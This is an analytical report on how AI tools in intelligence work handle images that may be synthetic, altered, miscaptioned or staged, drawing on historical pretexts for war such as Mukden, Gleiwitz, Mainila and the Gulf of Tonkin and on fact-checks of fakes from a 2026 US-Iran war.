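# AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis When the Evidence May Be Synthetic

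## How images become intelligence, and what AI tools do along the way

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgments that a government can act on. Much of that information is visual, including satellite pictures, drone video and, increasingly, photographs and clips that strangers post online. Analysts now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort and describe this material. Meanwhile, generative AI (models that produce text, images or video on request) has made convincing false pictures easy to make. This report is about what happens when an AI tool handles a picture that somebody has invented, altered, relabelled or staged.

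*AI and Expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a missile site or sit in on a foreign government's meetings, so they have a service observe and interpret events for them. A president who reads that a neighbour has shelled a border post has usually seen nothing first hand, and has to rely on the people who handled the report to have checked it.

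### From the camera to the briefing

*Intelligence Basics*, an introduction from Harvard's Belfer Center, divides intelligence work into steps known as the intelligence cycle. Officials set priorities, often with policymakers' input. Agencies then collect, process and analyse information and pass the result to their customers. Real work is messier, but these steps are good enough for following one picture through the process.

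Suppose a photograph of a burning border post appears on a messaging app, with a caption blaming the neighbouring state's artillery. An officer who collects public material copies it and notes the account, the time and the link. The officer can look into the account's history but usually knows nothing about the camera, since many platforms strip out the technical data that phones store in image files. A satellite picture of the same spot is much easier to trace, because somebody ordered it and the operator knows which sensor took it, from which orbit and when.

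The next step is processing, in which specialists fit the satellite picture to a map and correct its distortions. Others translate the photograph's caption, tag the photograph with a location and remove duplicates. They check that each image is usable and correctly filed, but not whether the post really burned.

An imagery analyst then reports what the picture shows: a building on fire, craters, three armoured vehicles. An all-source analyst, who works with every kind of reporting, compares this with intercepted messages, human sources and the press, and forms a view of who did what. The National Academies' *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019) describes the key function of most analysts as making sense of information about the world. That work depends on reliable information, but an analyst with two hours to review forty items will tend to assume that someone earlier in the process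 has checked them.

Supervisors, editors and colleagues in other agencies review the draft, testing its argument, sourcing and wording. They work mostly from text. A briefer then gives the decision-maker a page or a few minutes of talk. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document does not include the alternative hypotheses and source biases the analyst considered. Any private doubt the imagery analyst had about the photograph is likely to be lost at this stage too.

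### Four kinds of false image

"Fake" is too loose a word for what can go wrong with the photograph, because the falsehood can sit in different places.

A synthetic image is one that a generative AI model has produced in whole or in part, like the picture of an explosion beside the Pentagon that spread on Twitter in May 2023. A manipulated image is a real one whose content somebody has altered, with or without AI. In July 2008, for example, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a photograph of a missile test with an extra missile copied into it. A real photograph with an AI-generated crater added fits both definitions, but the overlap matters little because in either case the deceiver has changed or invented the picture itself.

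A miscaptioned image is unaltered, but its caption gives a false place, date or event. In May 2012 the BBC illustrated a massacre in the Syrian town of Houla with a photograph that Marco di Lauro had taken in Iraq in 2003. A staged scene is a real recording of an event that people acted out to deceive. In 2014 a Norwegian film crew used actors in Malta to make the "Syrian hero boy" video, in which a child appears to rescue a girl under sniper fire.

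A pixel test examines an image file for traces of generation or editing, such as noise that does not match a camera's sensor, or repeated patches. It can catch synthetic and manipulated images, but it sometimes misses them. Even a perfect pixel test would correctly pass the Houla photograph and the raw footage from Malta, because both were recorded by a real camera and neither file was altered. The deception was in the photograph's caption and in the staging of the scene filmed in Malta.

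Better detectors will not catch a state that stages an attack on its own border post, photographs the result with an ordinary camera, and hands over the untouched originals. To expose the staging, someone has to compare the photographs with facts from other sources.

### Four jobs for AI

AI tools now do, or could do, four different jobs along this path. A fabricated input causes a different problem in each, though people often discuss the four as one thing.

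Finding objects in imagery is the best-established use of AI tools. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated public page from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, describes the agency's systems. The best known is Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and whose imagery work NGA took over in January 2023. It detects and identifies objects in images and video, directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, and sends its detections to several other platforms. A second programme, ASPEN, is a five-year modernisation that began in May 2023. It is meant to help analysts handle a near tripling of incoming data, partly by establishing what normal activity at a site looks like so that departures stand out.

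A model trained to detect armoured vehicles will also detect them in a fabricated image. The detection accurately describes the image, even if the vehicles were never at the site. Later in the process, only a label, a place and a time may remain, so a user who sees "three armoured vehicles" at a map reference has no image to question. A steady supply of false images could also do slower damage by distorting what a system treats as normal at a site.

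The NGA safeguards that the page describes concern the model. The agency has a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models for robustness and reliability, and it separately labels products that machines make without human involvement. But an accredited model given a fake image can still count vehicles that never existed. NGA's main protection is that much of its imagery comes from satellites whose operators it knows, and this protection weakens as images from the open internet enter the same systems. Alerts can also help expose a fake, because NGA sends them to collectors as well as analysts. If a fake image shows a damaged border post, a new satellite pass may show that the post is intact.

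Authenticity screening is the only job in which the AI tool is meant to catch fabricated inputs. The tool is usually a detector, a model that scores how likely an image is to be synthetic or manipulated. Missing a fake can be worse than not testing at all, because someone may record the image as "checked" and later readers will assume the check also covered the caption and the event. A detector can also flag a genuine image, which gives anyone the image incriminates an excuse to dismiss it.

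Retrieving and summarising reports looks like the safest of the four tasks, and managers have treated it that way. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington policy group, found that managers of analysts had banned generative AI or severely limited it. Those who allowed it kept to narrow uses such as summarising documents, which language models already did well. This is a sensible way to limit what the model makes up, but it does nothing about fabrications in the documents. If five reports describe the dawn photograph, a search tool will return all five, and an accurate summary may say that several reports describe an artillery attack, even though they all describe the same image. The summary can also easily omit a qualifier such as "according to an unverified post".

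Drafting assessments is the newest job for AI tools and the hardest to check. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that generative AI becomes a co-author of the reasoning because it influences how analysts frame a problem before anyone reaches a conclusion. In the border case, a first draft might open with the question of which unit fired on the post, which assumes that someone did. An analyst who carefully corrects the draft may never question that assumption. Pfaff also warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative, and that analysts may give them too much weight and accept them uncritically under time pressure.

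Pfaff's argument that AI cannot think is weaker. Pfaff supports it by noting that a language model, if asked, will answer that it cannot generate new knowledge, but a model's description of itself is poor evidence either way. The warning does not depend on this argument, because a fluent draft based on a false photograph misleads its reader whether or not any thinking went into it.

Errors can also add up when one tool's output becomes the next one's input, so the conclusion can be false even if each tool does its job tolerably well. For example, an object finder identifies three vehicles in a photograph. A detector passes the photograph, which is real but eleven years old. A summary tool then writes that imagery and several reports describe an attack, and a drafting tool wrongly attributes the attack to the neighbour's forces.

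### How far agencies had gone by late 2026

Even with the restrictions that SCSP described in 2024, the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI that year, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). By 2026 the CIA was talking publicly about using it throughout its analysis.

The most specific account comes from a speech on 9 April 2026 by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, reported in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. Ellis said that AI "coworkers" inside its analytic platforms would help draft key judgments (the headline conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and pick out trends for people to review. He said they would not do analysts' thinking for them, and that within a decade officers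 would manage teams of AI agents.

AI tools can check a draft against tradecraft standards, the written rules that US intelligence analysis has to meet on matters such as sourcing, uncertainty and argument. This check is useful but limited. A tool can confirm that a draft cites its sources and states its uncertainty, but it cannot tell from the text that a photograph used as evidence shows a different country from the one described.

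Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One wrote that the agency used AI to generate the report, while Semafor wrote that no human was involved. Neither gave the report's subject, the model, or what review it went through before anyone relied on it. The discrepancy matters because an AI-drafted report that people reviewed closely differs greatly from one that went straight to a customer. Until the CIA says more, it is safer to assume only that AI generated the report, not that no human was involved.

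The agency's director was less specific but more ambitious in tone. John Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, spoke on 30 June of "widespread adoption of AI". He said that buying a new technology for the whole agency had often taken three years or more, including at least nine months of security assessment. The CIA now aimed to complete most acquisitions within six months, and had made nearly 400 in half a year. He said the agency would take "smart risks", experiment and correct course, but people would still make the decisions.

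A policy of learning from errors offers less protection in intelligence analysis than it does for most software, because the errors can be harder to notice. A program crash is obvious at once, but a false picture that supports what everybody already expected may go undetected for years, if it is ever detected.

Writers in and around the intelligence services disagree about the pace. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, writes in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the services risk becoming obsolete before they know it. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes replacing the cycle with simultaneous collection, analysis and dissemination, which would also remove some of the pauses in which a person might look twice at a photograph. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, is more worried, and argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms that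 reward speed and easy reading can gradually make restraint harder to sustain, and that this pressure rarely produces an immediate error.

Speed and checking are sometimes compatible. The Cipher Brief argues optimistically that AI tools could record each step of an analyst's work, giving customers a searchable log of the analysis instead of a bare summary. Such a log would preserve the doubt about the dawn photograph, but only if somebody had that doubt in the first place. Methods for checking machine work also lag behind its use. Pfaff wrote in June 2026 that existing policy and tradecraft did not yet establish how to validate a machine's judgment or audit AI's influence on a product.

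Much classified practice is unknown to outsiders. NGA's public page lists no tool for screening imagery for authenticity, but this is only weak evidence that the agency lacks one, since it would have good reason not to advertise how it catches fakes. Outsiders also do not know whether pictures from the internet are run through a detector for fakes before an object finder processes them, what error rates the agencies accept, or whether a doubt recorded at collection is still attached when a model writes the summary. The public information is nearly all American, and much of it comes from talks to technology companies, where officials have strong reason to stress speed.

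The rest of this report addresses three questions. How should a tool mark an item that may not be what it is presented as, so that the mark, called an authenticity flag, reaches everyone who relies on the item? How sure can an analyst be after the checks, and how should the analyst convey that to the decision-maker? How can tools that copy, merge and rephrase reports avoid making a false account of who attacked whom look better supported than it is?

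## Fabricated pretexts for war

Governments have gone to war over incidents much like the hypothetical burning of a border post in the last section. A fabricated pretext is a false or distorted incident used to justify force. One kind is the false-flag operation, in which a party carries out or fakes a hostile act so that someone else gets the blame.

Three other things are easy to mistake for a fabricated pretext. In an honest error, people sincerely report an attack that never happened. In a provocation, a state goads its opponent into striking first, so the attack is real. A government can also exploit a real incident that it did not provoke. In February 1965, for example, Vietnamese guerrillas attacked an American base at Pleiku, and the United States began a bombing campaign it had been considering for months.

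A case can move between these categories, because plans change and people cover up mistakes. It therefore helps to ask what was false: the act, its attribution, a document, or the interpretation of true facts.

### Mukden, Gleiwitz and Mainila

In 1931 some officers of Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, wanted a war with the Chinese forces there. Two of them, Itagaki Seishirō and Ishiwara Kanji, first hoped to provoke the Chinese into an incident. When Tokyo sent a general to restrain the army, they decided they could not wait and staged one themselves. On the night of 18 September a lieutenant set off a small charge beside the track near Mukden, about 800 metres from a Chinese barracks. The army blamed the Chinese, attacked the barracks, and within five months had overrun Manchuria.

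The explosion near Mukden was real, but the Japanese army lied about who caused it. From the start, the physical evidence fit the army's account poorly. The blast damaged only about a metre and a half of rail on one side, and a train crossed the spot minutes later and reached Mukden safely. The army also had artillery in place in the city, ready to shell Chinese troops the next morning.

The League of Nations sent a commission under the British politician Lord Lytton, but Japan had already set up a puppet state in Manchuria by the time the commission arrived in spring 1932. *Manchurian Dispute*, a newspaper report from December 1932, quotes the commission's finding that the Japanese operations "cannot be regarded as measures of legitimate self-defence". The commission added that officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves, and it did not say who had planted the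 charge. Some of this caution was diplomatic. The five members had no real doubt about Japan's guilt, but the French member insisted that the report not portray Japan as the aggressor. Anyone who judges the evidence by the report's wording, as an AI summarizer easily might, will think the case was more open than it was.

Participants described the plot after the Second World War, but the false version still appears in some unlikely sources. A catalogue summary at the Library of Congress still attributes the explosions to "anti-Japanese activists", although it correctly calls the incident a pretext. A search tool that treats national libraries as reliable would repeat the Kwantung Army's story about who did it.

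Germany's staged incidents of 1939 were cruder. On the evening of 31 August, SS men led by Alfred Naujocks posed as Polish insurgents, seized the radio station at Gleiwitz, just inside Germany, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man with Polish sympathies whom the police had arrested the day before. Elsewhere on the border, the SS dressed murdered concentration-camp prisoners in Polish uniforms.

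Around midday, hours before the raid, Hitler had signed the order to invade Poland. Outsiders could not know that, but they could see an army massed on the border and a weeks-long press campaign alleging Polish atrocities. Britain and France entered the war on 3 September despite the story. Naujocks described the operation in a 1945 affidavit for the Nuremberg trial.

On 26 November 1939 the Soviet government announced that Finnish artillery had shelled the village of Mainila, on the Soviet side of the border, killing four soldiers and wounding nine. Finnish border guards had heard the shots, noted the times and concluded that the guns were on the Soviet side. The Finnish command had also moved its artillery out of range of the village. Finland proposed a joint inquiry. Moscow refused, renounced the two countries' non-aggression pact, and invaded on 30 November. The claim that Finland fired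 the shells was false, and the reported casualties probably were too. In the 1990s the Russian historian Pavel Aptekar found that the daily reports of Soviet units in the area recorded no losses.

### The Gulf of Tonkin: what the ships detected

The Gulf of Tonkin is the most useful of these cases for people who build or use analytic tools, because nobody staged anything there. In the summer of 1964 the American destroyer *Maddox* was listening to communications along the coast of North Vietnam while South Vietnamese crews raided that coast in a secret US-backed programme. On 2 August three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*. That attack was real, but President Lyndon Johnson's administration left out of its account that the destroyer had fired three warning shots first. On 4 August the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack. Johnson ordered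 air strikes in reply, and on 7 August Congress passed the resolution that became the legal basis for the wider war.

The second Gulf of Tonkin attack never happened. The fullest account of the error is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a study by Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The study appeared in a classified NSA journal in 2001 and drew on 122 relevant intelligence products, compared with 15 for the agency's official version.

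At 18:15 local time, a US Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, sent a top-priority warning that the North Vietnamese might be planning an operation against the destroyers that night. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, therefore expected an attack before the radars showed anything. There were thunderstorms, with waves of up to six feet, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) reports that one important radar on each ship was out of order.

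From about 20:00, contacts appeared on the radar screens and vanished again. At 21:34 the *Maddox* picked up what looked like a boat 9,800 yards away, closing at nearly 40 knots. Three minutes later, at 6,200 yards, it seemed to turn sharply, which the ship's combat information centre took as a sign that it had launched a torpedo. This reading was doubtful, because North Vietnamese boats were supposed to launch from under 1,000 yards, but it put the sonar operators on alert and sent both ships into violent evasive turns. The operators reported more torpedoes with each turn. Officers later worked out that they had been hearing the noise of the ships' own propellers reflected off the rudders. The *Turner Joy* detected no torpedoes on its sonar all night.

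The crews' belief that they were under attack was producing new evidence of an attack. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds. Targets disappeared as soon as the gunners seemed to hit them, whereas the boats hit two days earlier had stayed afloat. Pilots flew to the positions that the *Maddox* gave them, dropped flares and found no boats. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who searched at low altitude for more than ninety minutes, saw only the two destroyers. A few sailors, however, reported seeing a searchlight, cockpit lights or a white streak in the water.

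Soon after the firing stopped, Herrick reported that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful". He blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a complete evaluation before anyone took further action. But in a later message that night, printed by the U.S. Naval Institute, he was "certain that original ambush was bonafide" and cited witnesses who had seen lights. Popular accounts tend to leave out this message and present Herrick as the sceptic whom Washington ignored. He doubted most of the battle but not its beginning, and wanted a search for wreckage in the morning.

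### The Gulf of Tonkin: what the intercepts contained

With the ships' evidence in this state, Washington leaned on the intercepts, and two of them did most of the work.

The first intercept, which was the basis for the 18:15 warning, was an order for three North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations", but it named no target and was only the opening part of a longer message. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or movement, which for boats could be a voyage. The US Navy's listening station at San Miguel, in the Philippines, translated the same intercept as a message about refuelling, but it gave its report a lower priority, and the report came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. At almost the same time as the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai itself reported that the one torpedo boat named in its warning was awaiting a tow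 to port.

The idea of an attack on the patrol came from the analysts at Phu Bai, which Herrick could not have known. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a rebuttal of Hanyok by the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, calls the warning prudent after the events of 2 August. That is fair, since most captains would rather have a false warning than none. But the warning was still treated as evidence after Phu Bai reported the tow, when it should have been discounted.

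The second intercept reached Washington that afternoon, while officials were worrying about Herrick's doubts. In NSA's translation, a North Vietnamese unit reported that it had shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". Officials took this for an after-action report, a unit's own account of a battle it has just fought.

Hanyok found several problems with this evidence. The San Miguel station intercepted the message at 22:50, about 45 minutes before the destroyers stopped firing. Someone had to write and encipher it first, so its contents probably dated from about the time of the first shots or earlier. It almost certainly described the fighting of 2 August. San Miguel's translation had "two comrades" where NSA's had two ships. NSA had also combined two messages. The second, which had its own serial number, described aircraft falling into the sea, and its writers had probably seen American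 flares and star shells from the coast.

NSA's analysts knew that the message was ambiguous. In what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss", they connected it with 4 August because the time of the intercept matched the time the ships said they were under attack. Officials then used the message to confirm the same reports that the analysts had relied on to interpret it. Herrick had been expecting an attack because of Phu Bai's warning, so the naval evidence had never been independent of the intercepts.

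On 2 August American stations had picked up North Vietnamese orders, position reports and even a confused attempt to recall the boats. On 4 August they heard nothing of the kind. Because the same stations had heard so much two days earlier, the lack of an attack message is strong evidence that there was no attack, although NSA is right to object that it isn't proof. The intercepts also showed that the North Vietnamese navy was instead salvaging two damaged boats. A North Vietnamese summary sent on 6 August covered the fighting of 2 and 5 August and mentioned nothing in between.

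### The Gulf of Tonkin: what reached Washington

That afternoon Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the senior commander in the Pacific, told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that there was a "slight possibility" that no attack had occurred, and advised waiting for something definite. Shortly before 17:00 McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff met and decided that the attack had occurred. They relied on five points: a searchlight and gunfire, the cockpit lights, the North Vietnamese claim to have fired on two aircraft, the two "sacrificed" boats, and Sharp's conclusion that the attack was real. Two of the five came from the same NSA translation, and Sharp's conclusion was an opinion about evidence they already had.

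It is unclear how much the translation mattered. Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the air strikes without the intercepts, but by the study's own timings, Johnson had approved the strikes about half an hour before NSA issued the translation. McNamara told senators in 1968 that the intercepts had justified the decision but had not been the deciding factor. Most likely, Johnson based his decision on the ships' reports and Phu Bai's warning, asked for confirmation when doubts came in, and got it from a bad translation.

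NSA's summaries were harder to excuse. In the first, early on 5 August, NSA admitted that the boats named in the warning had apparently not taken part, but suggested that boats from a different base had carried out the attack. The boats known to be stationed there carried no torpedoes, and Hanyok calculates that they would have had to travel 58 per cent faster than their top speed. A later summary claimed that the intercepts "demonstrate irrefutably" a planned attack. It included the line "Khoai had met the enemy", which Hanyok eventually traced to an intercept that read "when you meet the enemy", an instruction for a future clash. The summaries cited no sources, so readers could not have discovered the discrepancy.

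In October an NSA officer compiled a chronology of the affair. It used six of the 59 relevant intelligence products, and all six could suggest hostile intent. NSA later drew on this chronology when congressional committees asked what had happened.

In NSA's rebuttal, Giles accepts that there was no attack but denies that anyone skewed the intelligence. Giles writes that the agency sent all its reports to its customers, that the chronology was an internal history, and that even the doubt about "comrades" reached the president. Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, replies that the chronology's covering memorandum did not describe it as an internal history. Some of the crucial texts are also missing from the archive, and Hanyok points out that these were finished, numbered products, not raw material that NSA would have routinely thrown away.

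Giles has a point about distribution, because the contrary reports existed and officials could have asked for them. But people in a crisis mostly read summaries, and Hanyok's argument about the summaries is stronger.

Hanyok found no order to mislead, and the staff involved insisted that they had not given in to pressure. His study concludes that they believed the attack had happened and explained away the contrary evidence. The U.S. Naval Institute article overstates Hanyok's findings when it says he concluded that some intercepts were falsified, since the study states that the material "was not manufactured".

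The falsehood was therefore in the interpretation, which one badly assembled document helped to support. An honest error that night became a fabricated pretext as people selected and reworded the evidence to support it. Officials were also somewhat opportunistic, as they had drafted a resolution authorising force in Southeast Asia two months earlier.

The truth took decades to become public. In 1972 NSA's deputy director conceded to a Senate official that the key intercept might refer to 2 August. Hanyok's study stayed classified for four years. According to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, the researcher Matthew Aid requested the study in April 2004, and the agency released it only after *The New York Times* reported that officials feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence on Iraq.

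A similar incident six weeks later suggests how easily the first could have ended differently. On 18 September 1964, two other American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs prepared another retaliatory strike, but this time they also ordered a search for debris. The searchers found no wreckage or oil slick, and Johnson did not retaliate.

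### Did the deception ever lie in the picture?

None of these four cases depended on a doctored image. A photograph of the damaged rail at Mukden or the body at Gleiwitz would have been genuine, and hardly anyone had a picture of the Gulf of Tonkin incident to dispute.

Still, these four famous cases predate digital photography, and governments then mostly made their accusations in speeches and diplomatic notes. In one later exception, Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures in July 2014 to blame Ukraine for shooting down a Malaysian airliner, and outside analysts found that the pictures had been misdated and altered. The falsehood was in the images themselves, although the aim was to shift blame after an atrocity rather than to create a pretext for war.

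Fabricators may also now have more reason to use synthetic images instead of staging incidents. Staging an incident takes several people, and some may later reveal it, as Naujocks and some of the Japanese officers did. One person can make a synthetic image. The old cases are therefore good evidence that image screening would miss most fabricated pretexts of the traditional kind, but weak evidence about what a fabricator would do today.

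### Announcing a fake in advance

On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US government said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, which would have been a staged scene in the terms used here. Officials said the video would show explosions, corpses, actors playing mourners, and military equipment made to look Ukrainian or Western.

There are good reasons to publicly expose a plan to fabricate a video as a pretext for war. If the video appears, viewers will have already heard that it is fabricated, and journalists will have details to check. The plotters also learn that they have been watched, and may give up. Speed matters too; the Lytton commission reported on the Mukden incident more than a year later, when its findings could no longer change much.

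At the State Department briefing the same day, Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked the spokesman, Ned Price, for the evidence. Price answered that his statement was itself the declassified information, and that publishing more could expose sources. Lee replied that a statement was not evidence, and brought up the government's claims about Iraqi weapons.

Lee was right about that, and the problem is not limited to one briefing. If the video appears, the announcement looks correct, and if it never appears, officials can say they deterred it. No video as elaborate as the one they described came out, although cruder videos from the Donbas did circulate later that month. That outcome does not show whether Russia abandoned the plan, never seriously meant to carry it out, or whether the source was mistaken.

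The announcement had some value because it was detailed. Officials predicted corpses, mourners and particular equipment before anyone had seen a video, so a close match would have been hard to attribute to chance. A warning that "they may stage something" would have had almost no value, because any later incident would fit it. An advance warning can also do harm by preparing people to dismiss a real attack on civilians, which might help someone who is planning one.

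### How common are false-flag operations?

Nobody has a reliable count of fabricated pretexts for war. The Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of conflict, lists more than 2,000 disputes since 1816 in which one state threatened or used force against another. Historians can name perhaps twenty false-flag operations that governments used, or meant to use, to justify force. Successful ones stay hidden, but even if the true number were five times as high, they would account for only about one dispute in twenty. This is a rough guess, and the share among individual border incidents is probably much lower, because a single dispute can involve dozens of them.

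Circumstances can make it much more likely that an incident was fabricated. At Mukden, Gleiwitz and Mainila, an army was ready to move, the damage was small compared with the response, and the accuser had something to gain from a war. But armies that face each other across a border also have real clashes, so these signs justify closer investigation without proving fabrication.

Evidence of a plan to stage an attack is not evidence that a particular incident was staged. In 1962 the US Joint Chiefs proposed Operation Northwoods, a plan to stage attacks to justify an invasion of Cuba, but the government never carried it out.

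### The accusation as a weapon

False-flag operations are rare, but accusations of them are easy to make, and governments make them often. In June 2025 Russia's foreign intelligence service alleged that Ukraine and Britain were planning to stage a torpedo attack on an American ship in the Baltic. In October 2025 Venezuela claimed that a false-flag attack was under way in waters near Trinidad, and blamed the CIA. Neither government published proof that outsiders could check. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, later accused the United States and Israel of a history of manufacturing such incidents, as the Iranian state outlet Press TV reported in *False flags won't save aggressors, Iran FM spokesman says* (2026). A general charge like Baghaei's is convenient because it can be applied to any later attack blamed on Iran.

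Western accusations need the same care. In November 2026, the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that Russian military intelligence had planned to kill Russian civilians at a border crossing near Kaliningrad, Russia's exclave on the Baltic, and blame Ukraine. *Russia 'planned to kill own civilians' in false-flag attack on Kaliningrad* (Rorhwell, 2026) adds that the attackers were to wear Ukrainian uniforms or carry planted evidence, and that the newspaper's sources compared the plan to Gleiwitz. *Russia Reportedly Planned Mass-Casualty False-Flag Attack Near Kaliningrad* (Lautman, 2026) reports that Poland sent counterterrorism units and reinforced the border.

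The deployment suggests that Warsaw took the threat seriously, but it does not show that the plot existed. All three publications that carried the story rely on *Rzeczpospolita*'s unnamed security sources. The report may well be true, but for now it is a specific allegation by an interested party about an attack that did not take place.

Attackers also deny what they have done by accusing others of staging it. In April 2022, Russian officials called the killings in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, a staged provocation. Satellite images showed bodies lying in the street while Russian troops still held the town.

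"It may have been staged" is a poor default for an AI tool, even if it sounds cautious. It is a claim that some party planned a deception, carried it out and kept it secret, and it usually implicates the victims or their allies. If a tool attached that suggestion to every disputed attack, it would be wrong most of the time, and it would give every real attacker a denial that seemed to come from a neutral source. A tool can record that Moscow or Warsaw alleges staging, along with any evidence they have offered, and list the attacker as not established until there is evidence of who was responsible.

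## What it means to flag an image as fake

Labeling an image "fake" can mislead readers as badly as carelessly suggesting it was staged, because they usually take the label to cover more than anyone checked. Assessing an image involves four separate questions: whether the file is unaltered; whether the caption gives the right place, date and event; whether the wider claim the image was posted to support is true; and who is responsible for what happened.

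An image should count as "unaltered" if nobody has changed anything that affects what it is evidence of. For example, a broadcaster may run real battlefield footage through AI tools that sharpen or stabilise it, and that does not make the footage deceptive. The example comes from IntelCenter's *Deepfakes*, an essay by the head of a firm that processes about 140,000 new images and videos a week from national security threat actors.

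Answering one question does not answer the others. The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes, produced examples of this within days. The first two in the table come from *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026), a fact-check for the Australian Associated Press. The third comes from *AI on the frontlines*, published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU).

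| Item | File | Caption | Wider claim | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of "CIA headquarters in Dubai" on fire | Real recording | Wrong: a residential fire in Sharjah in 2015 | Iran hit a CIA building: no evidence | The video shows no attack |
| Picture of Ali Khamenei's body under rubble | Synthetic | Wrong | Iran's supreme leader was dead: true | The United States and Israel |
| Video of Benjamin Netanyahu speaking Farsi | Real picture, AI-generated voice | Misleading: he does not speak Farsi | He was urging Iranians to overthrow their government: true | His own official account posted it |
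| Photograph of the damaged rail at Mukden, 1931 | Unaltered | Right | Somebody blew up the track: true | Japanese officers, not the Chinese |
| "Before and after" pictures of a radar in Qatar | "After" picture manipulated | Wrong country | Iran hit the radar: true. Iran destroyed it: unproven | Iran |
| Photograph of graves at Minab | Unaltered | Right | A strike killed many children: true | Not visible in the photograph |

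The word "deepfake" can convey little about a video. It accurately describes the voice in the Netanyahu video, but a reader would naturally conclude that the message came from an impostor, when it came from the prime minister's office.

Staged scenes can be false in different ways. The film shot in Malta had a false caption. If a photograph of the dead man at Gleiwitz had been captioned "body at the radio station", the file would have been genuine and the caption accurate, and only the wider claim would have been false.

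### The radar in Qatar

In the first days of the US-Iran war, the *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned English-language daily, posted two satellite pictures on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike "completely destroyed" it. The altered picture drew millions of views as it spread in several languages, according to the AFP report *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026).

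German broadcaster DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image, dated 10 February 2025, of a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. Somebody had used AI to turn that image into the "after" picture. The clearest giveaway was a row of cars parked in identical positions in both pictures, which were supposedly taken more than a year apart, before and after an air attack. Some buildings had also changed shape, and Summers noticed extra structures at the top and bottom of the frame. A check for Google's hidden AI watermark came back positive.

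The image was altered and its caption named the wrong country, but Iran did attack the base in Bahrain. Genuine satellite images showed damage there, including to a white dome that appears in both *Tehran Times* pictures, though the real damage differed in detail from the fake damage. The Space Review identifies the destroyed equipment as satellite communications terminals, not a radar.

Iran had also hit an AN/FPS-132 in Qatar, a large, fixed, three-panel radar that can detect ballistic missiles up to 5,000 kilometres away. Ynetnews reported that Planet Labs satellite images showed damage from 28 February at the radar site near Al-Khor, north of the American air base at Al Udeid. According to Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar*, debris from one panel had fallen onto the roof of the main building, and there were traces of water from firefighting. The other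 two panels may still have worked.

In April, Al Jazeera published photographs of burnt components and wiring. The Aviationist (2026) judged them consistent with the satellite images, but could not tell from them whether the radar still partly worked or how long repairs would take. No government had officially commented on the damage.

The newspaper was therefore right that Iran hit the radar, but the evidence does not show that Iran completely destroyed it. Calling the radar "American" is also only half right, since Qatar bought it from the United States.

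Someone who sees only the label "fake" is likely to reason like this:

1. The picture of the destroyed radar is fake.
2. If the picture offered as evidence for a claim is fake, the claim is false.
3. Therefore Iran did not hit the radar.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is true, but the second is false. A fake picture neither supports the claim nor counts against it. The strength of the claim depends on the remaining evidence, which here included genuine satellite images of damage.

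A more sensible version of the second premise is that people with real proof seldom need to forge it, so a forgery should make us at least somewhat more doubtful. This is sometimes right. If a government controls the site of an alleged attack and can send photographers there whenever it likes, a forgery is a bad sign. But an Iranian newspaper could not send a photographer to a radar station in Qatar, and DW notes that many commercial satellite companies had limited public access to their sharpest images during the war. The newspaper would probably have lacked a good picture even after a successful strike, so the forgery is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. It is a stronger reason to trust the newspaper's next picture less.

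The published fact-checks were mostly careful, but a tool could easily misuse them. Summers writes "The claim is false" about the radar pictures, then explains that they do not show Al Udeid. The same article mentions missiles striking Al Udeid and real damage in Bahrain, so anyone who reads all of it will see that the verdict is about the pictures and their caption. Software that stores the claim as "Iran destroyed a radar in Qatar" and the verdict as "false" will lose that distinction. Chopra's report is accurate about the forgery but does not mention the damage to the real radar.

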